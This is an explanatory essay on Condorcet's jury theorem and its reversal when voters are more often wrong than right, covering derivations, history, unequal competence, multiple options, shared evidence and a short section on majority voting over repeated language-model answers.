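# When voters are more often wrong than right: the reversed jury theorem and majority control of AI-driven institutions

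## What does the jury theorem say when voters are more often wrong than right?

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that settle a question by majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–94), a French mathematician, philosopher and politician, published the analysis behind it in 1785 in his *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions*. The theorem's familiar form is that if every voter is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently of one another, then the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. Philosophers and political scientists use it to argue that democracies tend to make good decisions as well as fair ones.

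The same mathematics shows that if every voter is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong, and adding voters makes it worse. Majority accuracy is the probability that the option with the most votes is correct. The reversal is the fall of majority accuracy towards zero as the group grows. The threshold is the level of voter competence below which adding voters lowers majority accuracy instead of raising it. In the simplest case, it is exactly one half.

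### The setting

Each of n voters picks one of two options, one of which is correct, and the option with more votes wins. The number n is odd, so a tie cannot happen. Every voter has the same probability p of picking the correct option, called the voter's competence. The voters are also independent, which means that whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such votes to repeated tosses of one coin that is biased towards the truth. If p is below one half, the coin is biased towards the wrong option.

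These are strong assumptions. Real voters differ in competence, ballots often list more than two options, and even secret votes are not independent if the voters have all read the same misleading report. Each of these can change the threshold or weaken the result, but the simplified case shows where the result comes from.

Competence in this sense depends on both the voter and the kind of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who are mostly right about guilt and innocence may well be mostly wrong in cases where a lying witness seems honest.

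Despite its name, the jury theorem fits a yes-or-no referendum better than an American criminal jury. *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) notes that these juries must reach a unanimous verdict and that jurors confer before they decide, so they fit neither the theorem's majority rule nor its assumption that voters decide independently.

### Which political questions have a correct answer

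The theorem applies only if one option is correct by some standard independent of the vote, because voters cannot be wrong more often than right about a question with no right answer. Haret (2024), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, contrasts two views of voting on this point. On the epistemic view, voters try to find out something that is true however they vote, so all of them can choose the wrong option. On the rival view, the correct option is whatever the people want, so a unanimous people cannot be mistaken.

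Some questions plainly belong to the epistemic side because they have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, even if voters never learn it and experts disagree about it. Examples are whether a defendant committed the crime, whether a new bypass will shorten the average journey through the town, and whether a benefits agency's automated system wrongly rejects more claimants than the clerks it replaced did.

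Other questions have no right answer apart from what the voters prefer. If a village votes on whether to paint its hall green or blue, and the colour matters only because of what the villagers like, then a majority for green settles the matter. The majority is not evidence about some further fact, so neither the hopeful theorem nor its reversal applies.

Most political questions lie between these cases. Hawthorne argues that, for at least some of them, voting can serve to identify which of several policy proposals will best promote the public good. That requires a public good that a majority can be wrong about. Theorists disagree about whether Jean-Jacques Rousseau's general will meets this condition. Several have used the jury theorem to explain why he thought the general will infallible. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* rejects this explanation. It argues that Rousseau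 took majority opinion to make up the content of the general will, not just to be good evidence of it. If so, the majority has nothing independent to be right or wrong about.

The jury theorem and its reversal both require political questions to have correct answers. A democrat who denies that they do avoids the reversal, but can no longer use the theorem to defend majority rule. A critic who claims that the majority was wrong must state the standard by which it was wrong. In a vote on closing a street to cars, for example, people can disagree because they expect different effects on traffic, which is a matter of fact, or because they care differently about quiet and convenience, which may not be. The ballot paper does not separate the two. It is meaningful to say that voters are more often wrong than right about the effects on traffic, but saying so about the whole question requires the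 more controversial view that values, too, can be correct or incorrect.

### The theorem and its mirror image

The majority is right when at least (n + 1)/2 of the n voters are right. For any number h of correct voters there are C(n, h) ways to choose who they are, where C(n, h) counts the different groups of h people that one can form from n. Each such pattern has probability p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), because independence allows the individual probabilities to be multiplied. Majority accuracy is the sum of these terms:

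P(n) = Σ C(n, h) p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), where h runs from (n + 1)/2 to n.

With three voters and p = 0.45, all three are right with probability 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.091. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.334, where the 3 counts the possible pairs of correct voters. The majority's probability of being right, P(3), is therefore about 0.425, a little lower than a single voter's 0.45.

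The full theorem has three cases. If p lies between one half and 1, P(n) rises with every two voters added and approaches 1. If p is exactly one half, P(n) stays at one half for every odd n. If p lies between 0 and one half, P(n) falls with every two voters added and approaches 0. Grossi (2021) proves the first case in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* and sets the other two as an exercise.

One way to do the exercise takes a few lines. Nothing in the formula knows which option deserves the label "correct". Swap the labels, and a voter who is right with probability p becomes a voter who picks the incorrect option with probability 1 − p. The probability that the majority lands on the incorrect option is then what the majority accuracy would be for voters of competence 1 − p. Since n is odd, exactly one of the two options wins, so the two probabilities add up to 1:

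accuracy at p = 1 − accuracy at (1 − p).

The reversed result therefore follows from the jury theorem by symmetry. In the example that 1000-Word Philosophy gives, 25 jurors who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 84.6% of the time. If each juror is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 15.4% of the time. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% if each voter is right 55% of the time, and zero if each is right 45% of the time.

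### What two more voters do

The symmetry argument starts from the jury theorem for voters who are more often right than wrong and reverses it. A direct proof doesn't rely on that theorem, and it also shows why adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Adding two voters to an odd number n keeps the total odd. The two new votes usually don't change the outcome, because they cancel out or the existing majority is too large for them to overturn. They can change it only if the first n voters are split by a single vote.

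Suppose the first n have produced a wrong majority by one vote, so that (n − 1)/2 of them are right. Two correct newcomers rescue the decision. The probability of that whole sequence is

When two voters join an odd-sized group of n, and each voter is independently right with probability p, the probability that the two new voters turn a wrong majority into a right one is C(n, (n + 1)/2) p^((n − 1)/2) (1 − p)^((n + 1)/2) × p², which equals p × C(n, (n + 1)/2) [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2).

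Now suppose the first n have produced a right majority by one vote. Two incorrect newcomers spoil it, and by the same bookkeeping this has probability

(1 − p) × C(n, (n + 1)/2) [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2).

The change in majority accuracy is the probability of a rescue minus the probability of a spoiling:

P(n + 2) − P(n) = (2p − 1) C(n, (n + 1)/2) [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2).

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor on the right except 2p − 1 is positive, so the right side has the same sign as 2p − 1. Rescues therefore outnumber spoilings at every group size when p is above one half. When p is below one half, the reverse is true, so adding a few more incompetent voters never helps, whatever the size of the group.

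For p = 0.45, going from one voter to three lowers the majority's chance of being right by 0.1 × 0.2475, or about 0.025, which again gives 0.425. Going from three to five lowers it by about 0.018, to 0.407. Each additional pair of voters lowers it further, but by a smaller amount.

In *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) wrote up a derivation of this elementary formula because they could find no compact and rigorous one in machine learning handbooks. Machine learning uses the same principle to combine many weak classifiers into a strong one. An earlier paper that studied majority rule at length had described the formula as an unpublished result.

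The law of large numbers shows that P(n) falls toward zero rather than levelling off above it. As n grows, the share of correct votes concentrates around p. If p is 0.45, the probability that this share exceeds 0.5, as a correct majority requires, therefore approaches zero.

Shteingart and colleagues prove the limit with Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how far a random quantity strays from its mean. They state the result for p above one half. By symmetry, when p is below one half, majority accuracy is below 4p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)² divided by n. For p = 0.45, this is 99/n. The bound is crude, since at 1,001 voters it allows an accuracy of almost 0.1 when the true figure is about 0.0007. But it goes to zero as n grows, which is enough to prove the limit.

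### How sharp the threshold is

The effect of a small shortfall in competence depends on the size of the group. The values below come from the formula, using the normal approximation for the larger groups.

| Voters | p = 0.45 | p = 0.49 | p = 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.485 | 0.4985 |
| 101 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 1,001 | 0.0007 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 10,001 | practically 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
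| 1,000,001 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.02 |

Whether voters are each right 49% or 51% of the time makes little difference to the accuracy of a committee's majority, but a large difference to that of a city's. In an electorate of 1,000,001, the majority is correct about 98% of the time if each voter is right with probability 0.501, and about 2% of the time if that probability is 0.499.

The correct option's expected lead is (2p − 1)n votes, while the random variation around that lead grows only in proportion to √n. When p is near one half, majority accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on (2p − 1)√n. The majority is right about 98% of the time when that product is 2 and about 2% of the time when it is −2. Going from 2% to 98% accuracy requires raising p from 0.40 to 0.60 with 101 voters, but only from 0.4999 to 0.5001 with 100 million.

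Such figures deserve little weight as forecasts. *Jury theorems*, a survey of the field, concludes that the thesis that huge groups are infallible is incorrect in almost all real applications, and unhelpful even as an idealisation of large-scale democracy. The reversed thesis, that huge groups below the threshold are infallibly wrong, deserves the same judgment, because both assume that a million people vote independently, which they never do.

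A survey of 2,000 people measures a proportion to within about two percentage points either way. That is far too coarse to show which side of such a sharp threshold an electorate is on when the proportion is close to one half. Claims that voters are slightly above or below one half therefore deserve little weight, and a useful estimate has to show a clear gap in either direction.

When p is below 1/2, a larger winning margin also makes the winning option less likely to be correct. Suppose that both options were equally likely to be correct before the vote. Grossi considers three voters with p = 2/3 who split two to one, and finds the majority's option twice as likely to be correct as the other. In general, each vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds that the winning option is correct by p/(1 − p). If p is 0.45, that factor is 9/11, so a lead of one vote leaves the winning option with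 a 45% chance of being correct, and a lead of ten votes leaves it with about 12%.

### The best jury

If p is below one half, P(n) is highest when n is 1. One voter drawn from the group is more likely to be right than a majority vote of three, three are more likely to be right than five, and the entire electorate is the least likely to be right. In the Finnish article *Kyllä kansa tietää* (roughly, "the people know, all right"), Nurmi observes that a majority can be less likely to be right than any of the jurors who compose it.

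The majority's low accuracy is a weak argument for handing the decision to one person, because that person is also right less than half the time. A fair coin is right exactly half the time, whichever option is correct. With p = 0.45, a single juror is right 29 percentage points more often than the majority of a panel of 101, but five points less often than the coin.

Juries with an even number of members make the point neatly. Let two voters decide, and let a coin break their ties. They are both right with probability p², and they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the coin is right half the time. The total is p² + p(1 − p), which is just p. The second juror has contributed nothing. Remove the first juror as well and only the coin remains, with its accuracy of one half. Strictly speaking, then, the best jury below the threshold has nobody in it. (Doing the opposite of what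 the jurors advise would beat even the coin, if one could be sure that they were below the threshold.)

A coin toss is a useful benchmark because a voter who knows nothing and guesses at random is right just as often. Voters who do worse than the coin must be drawn towards the wrong option by something more than ignorance. This doesn't mean that governments should decide by coin toss. The model assumes that all voters are equally likely to be wrong, so it includes no better-informed person who could decide instead.

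### Condorcet, Laplace and Black

The reversal is not a modern objection to Condorcet. He raised it himself.

Condorcet had begun the *Essai* at the request of Turgot, the reforming minister of Louis XVI. According to Poisson, a French mathematician who returned to the subject in 1835, Condorcet was the first to try to determine the probability that a majority decision is right. *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* calls the book one of the most cited and least read works in voting theory. Its structure may be part of the reason. It opens with a 191-page *Preliminary Discourse*, which Condorcet wrote to persuade readers who would not follow the algebra, and continues with some 300 pages of mathematics.

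In that *Discourse*, Condorcet warned that a very large assembly cannot consist of very enlightened people. He thought its members would probably be both ignorant and prejudiced on many subjects, and that each voter's probability of being right on those subjects would fall below one half. The risk of a false decision then grows with the size of the assembly. He concluded that a democratic constitution could be dangerous for an unenlightened people.

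The theorem keeps p fixed as n grows, but Condorcet thought p would fall as an assembly took in more people, because few people are well informed. Expansion alone can then push p below 1/2. A majority of 25 members, each with a competence of 0.6, is right about 85% of the time. If the body grows to 10,001 members and each member's competence falls to 0.49, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Whether larger bodies are less competent is an empirical question.

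This fits the rest of the book. Urken reports that Condorcet repeatedly ranked the enlightenment of the voters above every other feature of a voting system, and granted that one enlightened leader may sometimes decide as well as a group of wise ones, or better. Urken also relays the historian Keith Baker's reading that, for Condorcet, it was rational for an individual to accept the authority of the state only if the community's judgment was more likely to be correct than the individual's own. Below the threshold, that condition fails for every voter in any group of three or more, because each voter's probability of being right, p, is larger than the majority's, P(n).

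Condorcet's answer was to raise p, the probability that a voter is right. According to the *Editors' Introduction* to a collection of his political writings, he expected public education to bring about mass enlightenment, and during the Revolution he drafted a comprehensive plan to reorganise French state schooling.

Pierre-Simon Laplace restated the reversal in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, first published in 1814. He considered assemblies in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, because the members know little about the subject, the subject needs delicate reasoning, or the truth runs against established prejudice. The majority will then probably be wrong, and there is more reason to fear this "as the assembly is more numerous". Laplace gave no derivation in that passage, presenting the result as common sense that calculation confirms. Much like Condorcet, he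 advised giving assemblies questions within the reach of most of their members and spreading information widely.

Laplace trusted judges more. In the next chapter, on tribunals, he assumed that a judge's probability of being right lies between one half and 1. Otherwise, he reasoned, a tribunal's decision would be as insignificant as chance, though below one half it would be worse than chance. This assumption rules out the reversal for courts, and Laplace offered little other support for it.

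Condorcet's *Essai* was then largely forgotten in the nineteenth century, according to the front matter of its Cambridge reissue. The Scottish economist Duncan Black revived its mathematics in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), and the modern literature on jury theorems grew from there. Edward Moore and Claude Shannon had rediscovered the same principle two years earlier, in a paper on building reliable circuits from unreliable electrical relays.

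## Where does the threshold lie when voters differ, share evidence or have several options?

The threshold of one half assumes that voters are equally competent, err independently and choose between two options. Unequal competence matters least in a large electorate, because average competence takes the place of p. Extra options and shared evidence matter more, because either can make a large majority wrong even when its members do better than chance.

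### Unequal voters

Suppose voters differ in competence, with an average of p̄. If n voters choose independently between two options, the expected number of correct votes is n times p̄, however competence is spread. The actual number has a standard deviation of at most √n/2, which is 50 votes among 10,000 and 500 among a million. The share of correct votes in a large group is therefore very likely to be close to p̄. If half the voters have a competence of 0.9 and the other half 0.2, the average is 0.55, and the majority in a very large group is almost certain to be right, just as if everyone's competence were 0.55.

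*Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) gives the general proof. As the group grows, majority accuracy approaches 1 if average competence settles above one half and 0 if it settles below. At exactly one half, the result depends on how competence is spread, and majority accuracy in a very large group can lie anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61. The upper figure occurs when just under half the members are always wrong and the rest are almost always right, so the majority is right only if all of the rest are right.

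In a small group, the majority can be right more than half the time even when the voters' average competence is below one half. Owen and colleagues give the example of three voters with competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0. Their average is 0.48, but the majority is right 51.8% of the time, because the first two outvote the third whenever both are right. The reverse can also happen. Three voters with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but their majority is right only 48.2% of the time.

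A 1989 result by Boland limits such exceptions. As Kanazawa (1998) reports it in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, a majority is more accurate than its average member if p̄ is above 1/2 + 1/(2n). Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" shows that a majority is less accurate than its average member if p̄ is below 1/2 − 1/(2n). Between these bounds, p̄ alone does not determine whether the majority is more accurate than its average member. This range runs from one third to two thirds for three voters and from about 0.495 to 0.505 for 101 voters, and it is negligible for a city.

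The average p̄ must also stay far enough from one half as the group size n grows. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) shows that majority accuracy approaches 1 if and only if (p̄ − 1/2)√n grows without limit. Swapping "right" and "wrong" as before, it approaches 0 if and only if (1/2 − p̄)√n grows without limit. Both results leave aside artificial groups in which nearly everyone is always right or always wrong.

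The majority of a large group can therefore be unreliable even if every voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose that the first two voters are always right and that each later voter, the i-th to join, is right with probability 1/2 + 1/i. The tenth voter is then right with probability 0.6 and the hundredth with probability 0.51. The first million voters are expected to cast only about 14 more correct votes than if they had all tossed coins, while the standard deviation of their number of correct votes is about 500. Their majority is right about 51% of the time, whereas the majority of the first three voters is always right.

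Unequal competence can make a majority more or less reliable, depending on the average. Kanazawa proved that unequal groups do better than equal ones with the same average when that average is above Boland's limit. For example, three voters of competence 0.7 produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time, while voters of competence 1, 1 and 0.1, who also average 0.7, always produce one. Below the mirror limit, unequal groups do worse. Three voters of competence 0.3 produce a correct majority 21.6% of the time, while voters of competence 0, 0 and 0.9, who also average 0.3, never do.

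Kanazawa took his result as support for diversity of opinion. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, object that it gives no such support. An unequal group can match an equal group's average competence only if some of its members are more competent than the equal group's members, and those more competent members account for the result.

The threshold also depends on the decision rule. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, a large electorate adopts a correct proposal only if average competence exceeds about two thirds. Kanazawa calculates that in a body of 100, such as the United States Senate, average competence of 0.505 is enough for the jury theorem to hold under simple majority, but 0.673 is necessary under a two-thirds rule.

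### Adding weaker members

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding less competent members lowers a group's average competence, but a larger group more easily overrules individual errors. The large-group theorems don't show whether a committee should admit two more people.

For a panel whose members all have competence p, the break-even point follows from the same counting of rescues and spoilings that proved the reversal. Let the two newcomers have competence q. When the panel splits by a single vote, it is p/(1 − p) times as likely to be right as wrong, so the newcomers help if

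(q/(1 − q))² > p/(1 − p).

For a panel with p = 0.8, the right side is 4, so q must exceed two thirds. Three such members are right 89.6% of the time. Adding two people of competence 0.55 lowers this to 84.7%, even though both are right more often than not. Adding ten thousand such people raises accuracy to almost 100%, because the size of the group more than makes up for the lower average competence.

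When a panel's members are each right less than half the time, the same condition allows newcomers who are also more often wrong than right to improve it. If p is 0.45, two newcomers raise the panel's accuracy if q exceeds about 0.475, so two people who are each right 48% of the time would help, although adding ten thousand such people would bring the panel's accuracy close to zero.

### The miracle of aggregation

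Voters' average competence also determines when a small informed minority can decide the result in a mostly ignorant electorate. The miracle of aggregation is the claim that it usually can, because the ignorant vote at random and their errors cancel.

Suppose that a share e of the voters is always right and everyone else is right with probability q. Average competence is then e + (1 − e)q, and a large majority is right only if

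e + (1 − e)q > 1/2, which means q > (1/2 − e)/(1 − e).

| Share always right (e) | Competence the others need (q) |
|---|---|
| 0% | above 0.5 |
| 1% | above 0.495 |
| 5% | above 0.474 |
| 10% | above 0.444 |
| 20% | above 0.375 |
| 30% | above 0.286 |

If the others guess at random, q is one half and any informed share is enough in a large electorate. Among 10,001 voters, an informed 1% raises majority accuracy from 50% to about 84%, and an informed 5% raises it to almost 100%.

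But the margin for error is small. With 5% of voters informed, the others' competence can fall only about 2.6 percentage points below one half, roughly half the informed share. If the others are right 45% of the time, average competence is 0.4775, and the majority of the same 10,001 voters is almost always wrong. The informed voters also have to be very accurate. If they are right 80% of the time instead of always, the others need a competence of 0.484.

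The argument therefore depends on uninformed voters having no common lean towards the wrong option, and political scientists dispute whether real electorates meet that condition. It also assumes that uninformed voters err independently. If they all follow the same slogan, their errors don't cancel, and they vote as a block of 95% that the informed 5% cannot outvote.

### More than two options

With three or more options, a voter can be right less than half the time and still be more likely to pick the right option than any other. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the jury theorem to plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half of them.

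In their model, each voter independently picks option 1 with probability p₁, option 2 with probability p₂, and so on up to option k. If a voter is more likely to pick the correct option than any single wrong one, the correct option is the most likely winner at every group size. Its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows because, again by the law of large numbers, each option's share of the vote settles near the probability that a voter picks it.

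List and Goodin's calculations show how fast this happens. The correct option comes first in each row, and a tie counts as a failure.

| Probability of picking each option | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.358 | 0.489 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.692 | 0.965 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.873 | nearly 1 |

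They prove that whichever option voters are most likely to pick will almost surely win a large vote. The proof doesn't require that option to be correct, so the theorem also has a reversed form, in which a wrong option almost surely wins. Suppose each voter picks the right option with probability 0.35, one wrong option with probability 0.40 and another with probability 0.25. This is the third row of the table with the labels changed. Among 1,001 voters, the more popular wrong option wins 96.5% of the time.

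These voters are below one half, but they are not below chance, which is one third with three options. They would beat a random guesser on any individual test and still lose the vote. It is easy to confuse three different facts about them:

- Being right less than half the time settles nothing by itself with three or more options. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the right option wins a large vote.
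- Being right less often than chance does settle it, for the worse. If the right option gets less than 1/k, the wrong options average more than 1/k, so at least one of them is ahead.
- Being outvoted by one popular wrong option is what actually produces the reversal, and it can happen anywhere below one half.

If voters choosing among k options pick the right one more than half the time, it is safe because no other option can match it. If they pick it between 1/k and half the time, the outcome depends on how their errors are spread. The threshold is 1/k when errors are spread evenly, and it rises towards one half as they concentrate on one wrong option. To say that an electorate is below the threshold, one therefore has to know how often voters choose the most popular wrong option as well as how often they choose the right one.

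A different voting rule helps only if voters know something that their first choices don't show. In the example where the right option gets 35% and the others get 40% and 25%, the right option wins a run-off between the top two if more than 60% of the third option's supporters prefer it. If those supporters split 35 to 40, like the other voters, it gets about 47% of the run-off vote and loses again. List and Goodin compared plurality rule with four rules that use full rankings and found only modest differences once the electorate was reasonably large. In every case, though, they assumed that voters were more likely to favour the right option than any other.

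The wording of the ballot can move voters across the threshold without changing what they know. Suppose a town has five bridge designs to choose from, and each voter picks the best one with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.15. In a plurality vote, the best design wins. If the ballot instead asks whether to build that design, and voters say yes only if they think it is the best, 60% say no and the town rejects it.

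The philosopher David Estlund raised this kind of problem against the jury theorem. The survey *Jury theorems* argues in reply that the problem arises only when one option is much more specific than the other, as when voters choose between one exact design and everything else. That reply is fair for a contest between two comparable proposals, but a referendum that sets one detailed plan against every alternative is closer to the bridge ballot.

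### Shared evidence

Independence is the least realistic of the three assumptions, even if voters never talk to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a group of economic advisers at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming, keeps them from communicating, and adopts the majority view. But the advisers all read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most competent economists will make the same mistake. The advisers may also share a theory that leads them to misread accurate figures. Even something unrelated to the evidence, such as bad weather that gives them all headaches, would correlate their errors.

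The advisers don't influence one another, but learning that one of them is wrong makes it more likely that the others are too, because it suggests that their shared evidence was misleading. Statisticians call such a shared influence a common cause. If we hold the common causes fixed (here the figures, the theory and the weather), learning that one adviser is wrong no longer changes the probability that another is.

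Competence then needs two measures. General competence is a voter's average success rate on all questions of one kind, such as recession forecasts. Specific competence is the voter's success rate on those questions when the evidence and circumstances are of a particular sort, such as when bank balance sheets look falsely healthy. General competence is the average of the specific competences, weighted by how often each sort of evidence and circumstances occurs.

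The ordinary theorem requires voters to be both independent and competent, and shared evidence makes it hard to meet both conditions at once. Voters who share evidence err independently only when the circumstances are held fixed in detail, but some circumstances are misleading, and in those voters are right less than half the time. Averaged over all circumstances, voters may look competent, but their errors are no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two assumptions are almost never justified together.

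Dietrich and Spiekermann respond with the competence-sensitive jury theorem, which requires independence only once the circumstances are fixed and lets specific competence fall below one half on some questions. The theorem instead assumes a tendency to competence: for any given distance from one half, specific competence lies that far above one half at least as often as it lies that far below. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more reliable, but their accuracy levels off below 1 unless voters are always competent.

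As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence favours the truth plus half the probability that it is neutral. This follows from applying the three cases of the original theorem to each type of question separately. If 70% of questions come with evidence that favours the truth, 10% with neutral evidence and 20% with misleading evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches 75%, and adding more voters cannot raise it further.

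Only the claim that adding voters helps requires the tendency to competence. Two more voters raise accuracy at a competence of 0.55 by exactly as much as they lower it at 0.45. Under the tendency to competence, questions of the first kind are at least as common as questions of the second, and the same holds at every other distance from one half, so the gains at least equal the losses. Without that tendency, a larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one.

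### Right 63% of the time, together right 40%

Suppose voters face two sorts of yes-or-no question. On 40% of questions the evidence is clear and each voter's competence is 0.9. On the other 60% the evidence is slightly misleading and each voter's competence is 0.45. A single voter is right 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 63% of the time, which is well above the 50% threshold. But the majority in a very large group is right on almost all the clear questions and almost none of the misleading ones, so it is right only about 40% of the time.

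| Voters | Clear questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.425 | 0.644 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.407 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.379 | 0.627 |
| 101 | practically 1 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 1,001 | practically 1 | 0.0007 | 0.40 |

This case violates the tendency to competence, because a competence of 0.45 is common and one of 0.55 never occurs. Three voters do slightly better than one, but accuracy falls as the group grows beyond three. The voters are far above one half when the evidence is clear, but a large group would be right on those questions even if its members were less competent. When the evidence is misleading, they are only just below one half, which is enough to make the majority in a large group wrong nearly every time.

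Conversely, a majority can be right more often than not even when each voter is usually wrong. If voters have a competence of 0.1 on 40% of questions and 0.55 on the other 60%, each voter is right only 37% of the time, but the majority in a very large group is right 60% of the time.

On a single question with fixed evidence, the average voter's chance of being right determines what a large majority will do. With two options, a very large majority is therefore right about as often as the evidence makes the average voter more likely to be right than wrong, and the size of that advantage hardly matters. Judging how reliable majorities are therefore requires results for each question, not an average over all of them. If a survey finds that citizens are right on 63% of political questions, majorities could still be unreliable, and they could be reliable even if the figure were 37%.

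A modest correlation is enough to do this damage. In the 63% case, the correlation between one voter's being right and another's is about 0.21. Arrhenius and Markström restate a theorem by Krishna Ladha that gives a lower bound on majority accuracy using only the voters' average competence and the correlations between pairs of them. If the correlations are small enough, that bound approaches 1 as the group grows. In the 63% case it approaches only about 0.26, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the majority does better than a coin toss. The majority's true accuracy in this case is higher than the bound, at 0.40.

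An opinion leader can also be a common cause. *Jury theorems* describes a model in which each voter copies the leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone with competence p. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if he doesn't copy and then judges correctly. The majority of a large group is therefore likely to be right when the leader is wrong only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is one sixth for p = 0.6. If voters copy more often than that, even millions of them are only as reliable as the leader.

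By the same arithmetic, copying a leader can help voters who are below the threshold. If p is 0.4 and voters copy the leader more than one time in six, the majority of a large group again sides with the leader. The majority is then right whenever the leader is, whereas without the leader it would almost always be wrong.

### Groups that face easy and hard questions

Most committees decide many questions and can't tell in advance which will prove misleading. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) used simulations and mathematical analysis and found that a moderate group size is often best for a mix of easy and difficult questions. This happens when easy questions are more common and accuracy on them is further above chance than accuracy on difficult questions is below it. The smaller group can be drawn at random from the larger one and need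 not consist of its best members.

The formula for the effect of adding two voters contains p(1 − p) raised to a power that grows with the group, so the effect shrinks faster the further p is from one half. If p is further from one half on easy tasks than on difficult ones, the gains on easy tasks shrink faster than the losses on difficult tasks, which produces a peak. If p is further from one half on difficult tasks, the losses shrink faster, and the best group is either a single person or a very large crowd.

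Published measurements suggest that the first situation is common. Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, collects average individual accuracies from four fields.

| Field | Easy tasks | Difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Election forecasts | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Economic forecasts | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.38 |

Suppose 60% of diagnoses are easy. With the medical figures, one doctor is right 65% of the time. A majority of seven is right about 71% of the time, and accuracy falls towards 60% as the panel grows beyond seven. This agrees with the Santa Fe Institute's account of the research, which puts the best size at around five to seven. Only a few doctors diagnose a misleading case correctly, and by chance they sometimes make up the majority of a small panel but almost never of a large one.

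A task counts as difficult in this work when most people get it wrong, so accuracy on difficult tasks is below one half by definition. The table shows how far below, which matters for the best size of a committee. For an electorate of millions, the share of difficult questions matters instead, and these averages don't show it.

According to the Santa Fe Institute, Galesic argues that choices between policies and candidates often have no right answer, and that everyone's opinion about a country's direction should count. She does not conclude that countries should replace national votes with small panels. The result therefore applies only to questions that have a right answer. On those questions, a large group facing misleading evidence is at the same disadvantage whether it is an electorate or a committee.

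Kao (2014) modelled animals that decide in groups and found that the noise in small groups protects them from the harm that correlated information does to larger ones.

Language models, the AI systems that generate text, offer an unusually clean test because their answers can be independent in a way that human votes almost never are. A program can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. If each answer is a fresh random draw, the answers are independent once the question is fixed. In *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy over a set of questions could first rise and then fall as the number of answers grew. They attributed this to the mix of questions, since more answers helped on the easy ones and hurt on the hard ones.

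The models in that experiment are now old, but the effect follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the model. Repeating a question and counting the answers reveals the answer a model is most likely to give. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the most common of a thousand answers will almost never be right.

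## How can people judge worse than a coin toss?

Voters who guess at random on a yes-or-no question are right half the time, so voters do worse than that on average only if something pushes many of them towards the wrong option. Psychologists and economists have described several possible causes, some with much better evidence than others.

A misleading clue can pull average competence below one half even if only a minority of voters follow it. If 80% of voters guess and the rest follow a clue that is right 30% of the time, average competence is 0.46, which is low enough that the majority in a large group will almost always be wrong.

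### Why a wrong answer can feel right

When two people disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, the more confident one is more likely to be right, but when they disagree about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. Koriat (2012) uses these examples in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* to illustrate a finding from his earlier *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008). People's confidence in an answer rises with the number of other people who would give it, whether or not the answer is true.

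The psychologist Koriat explains this by how people reach an answer. They call to mind a few considerations, choose the answer that most of these favour, and feel more confident the more the considerations agree. People with similar experience draw their considerations from much the same stock. If most of that stock favours a false answer, most people will choose it, and they will feel surer than the few who choose the true one.

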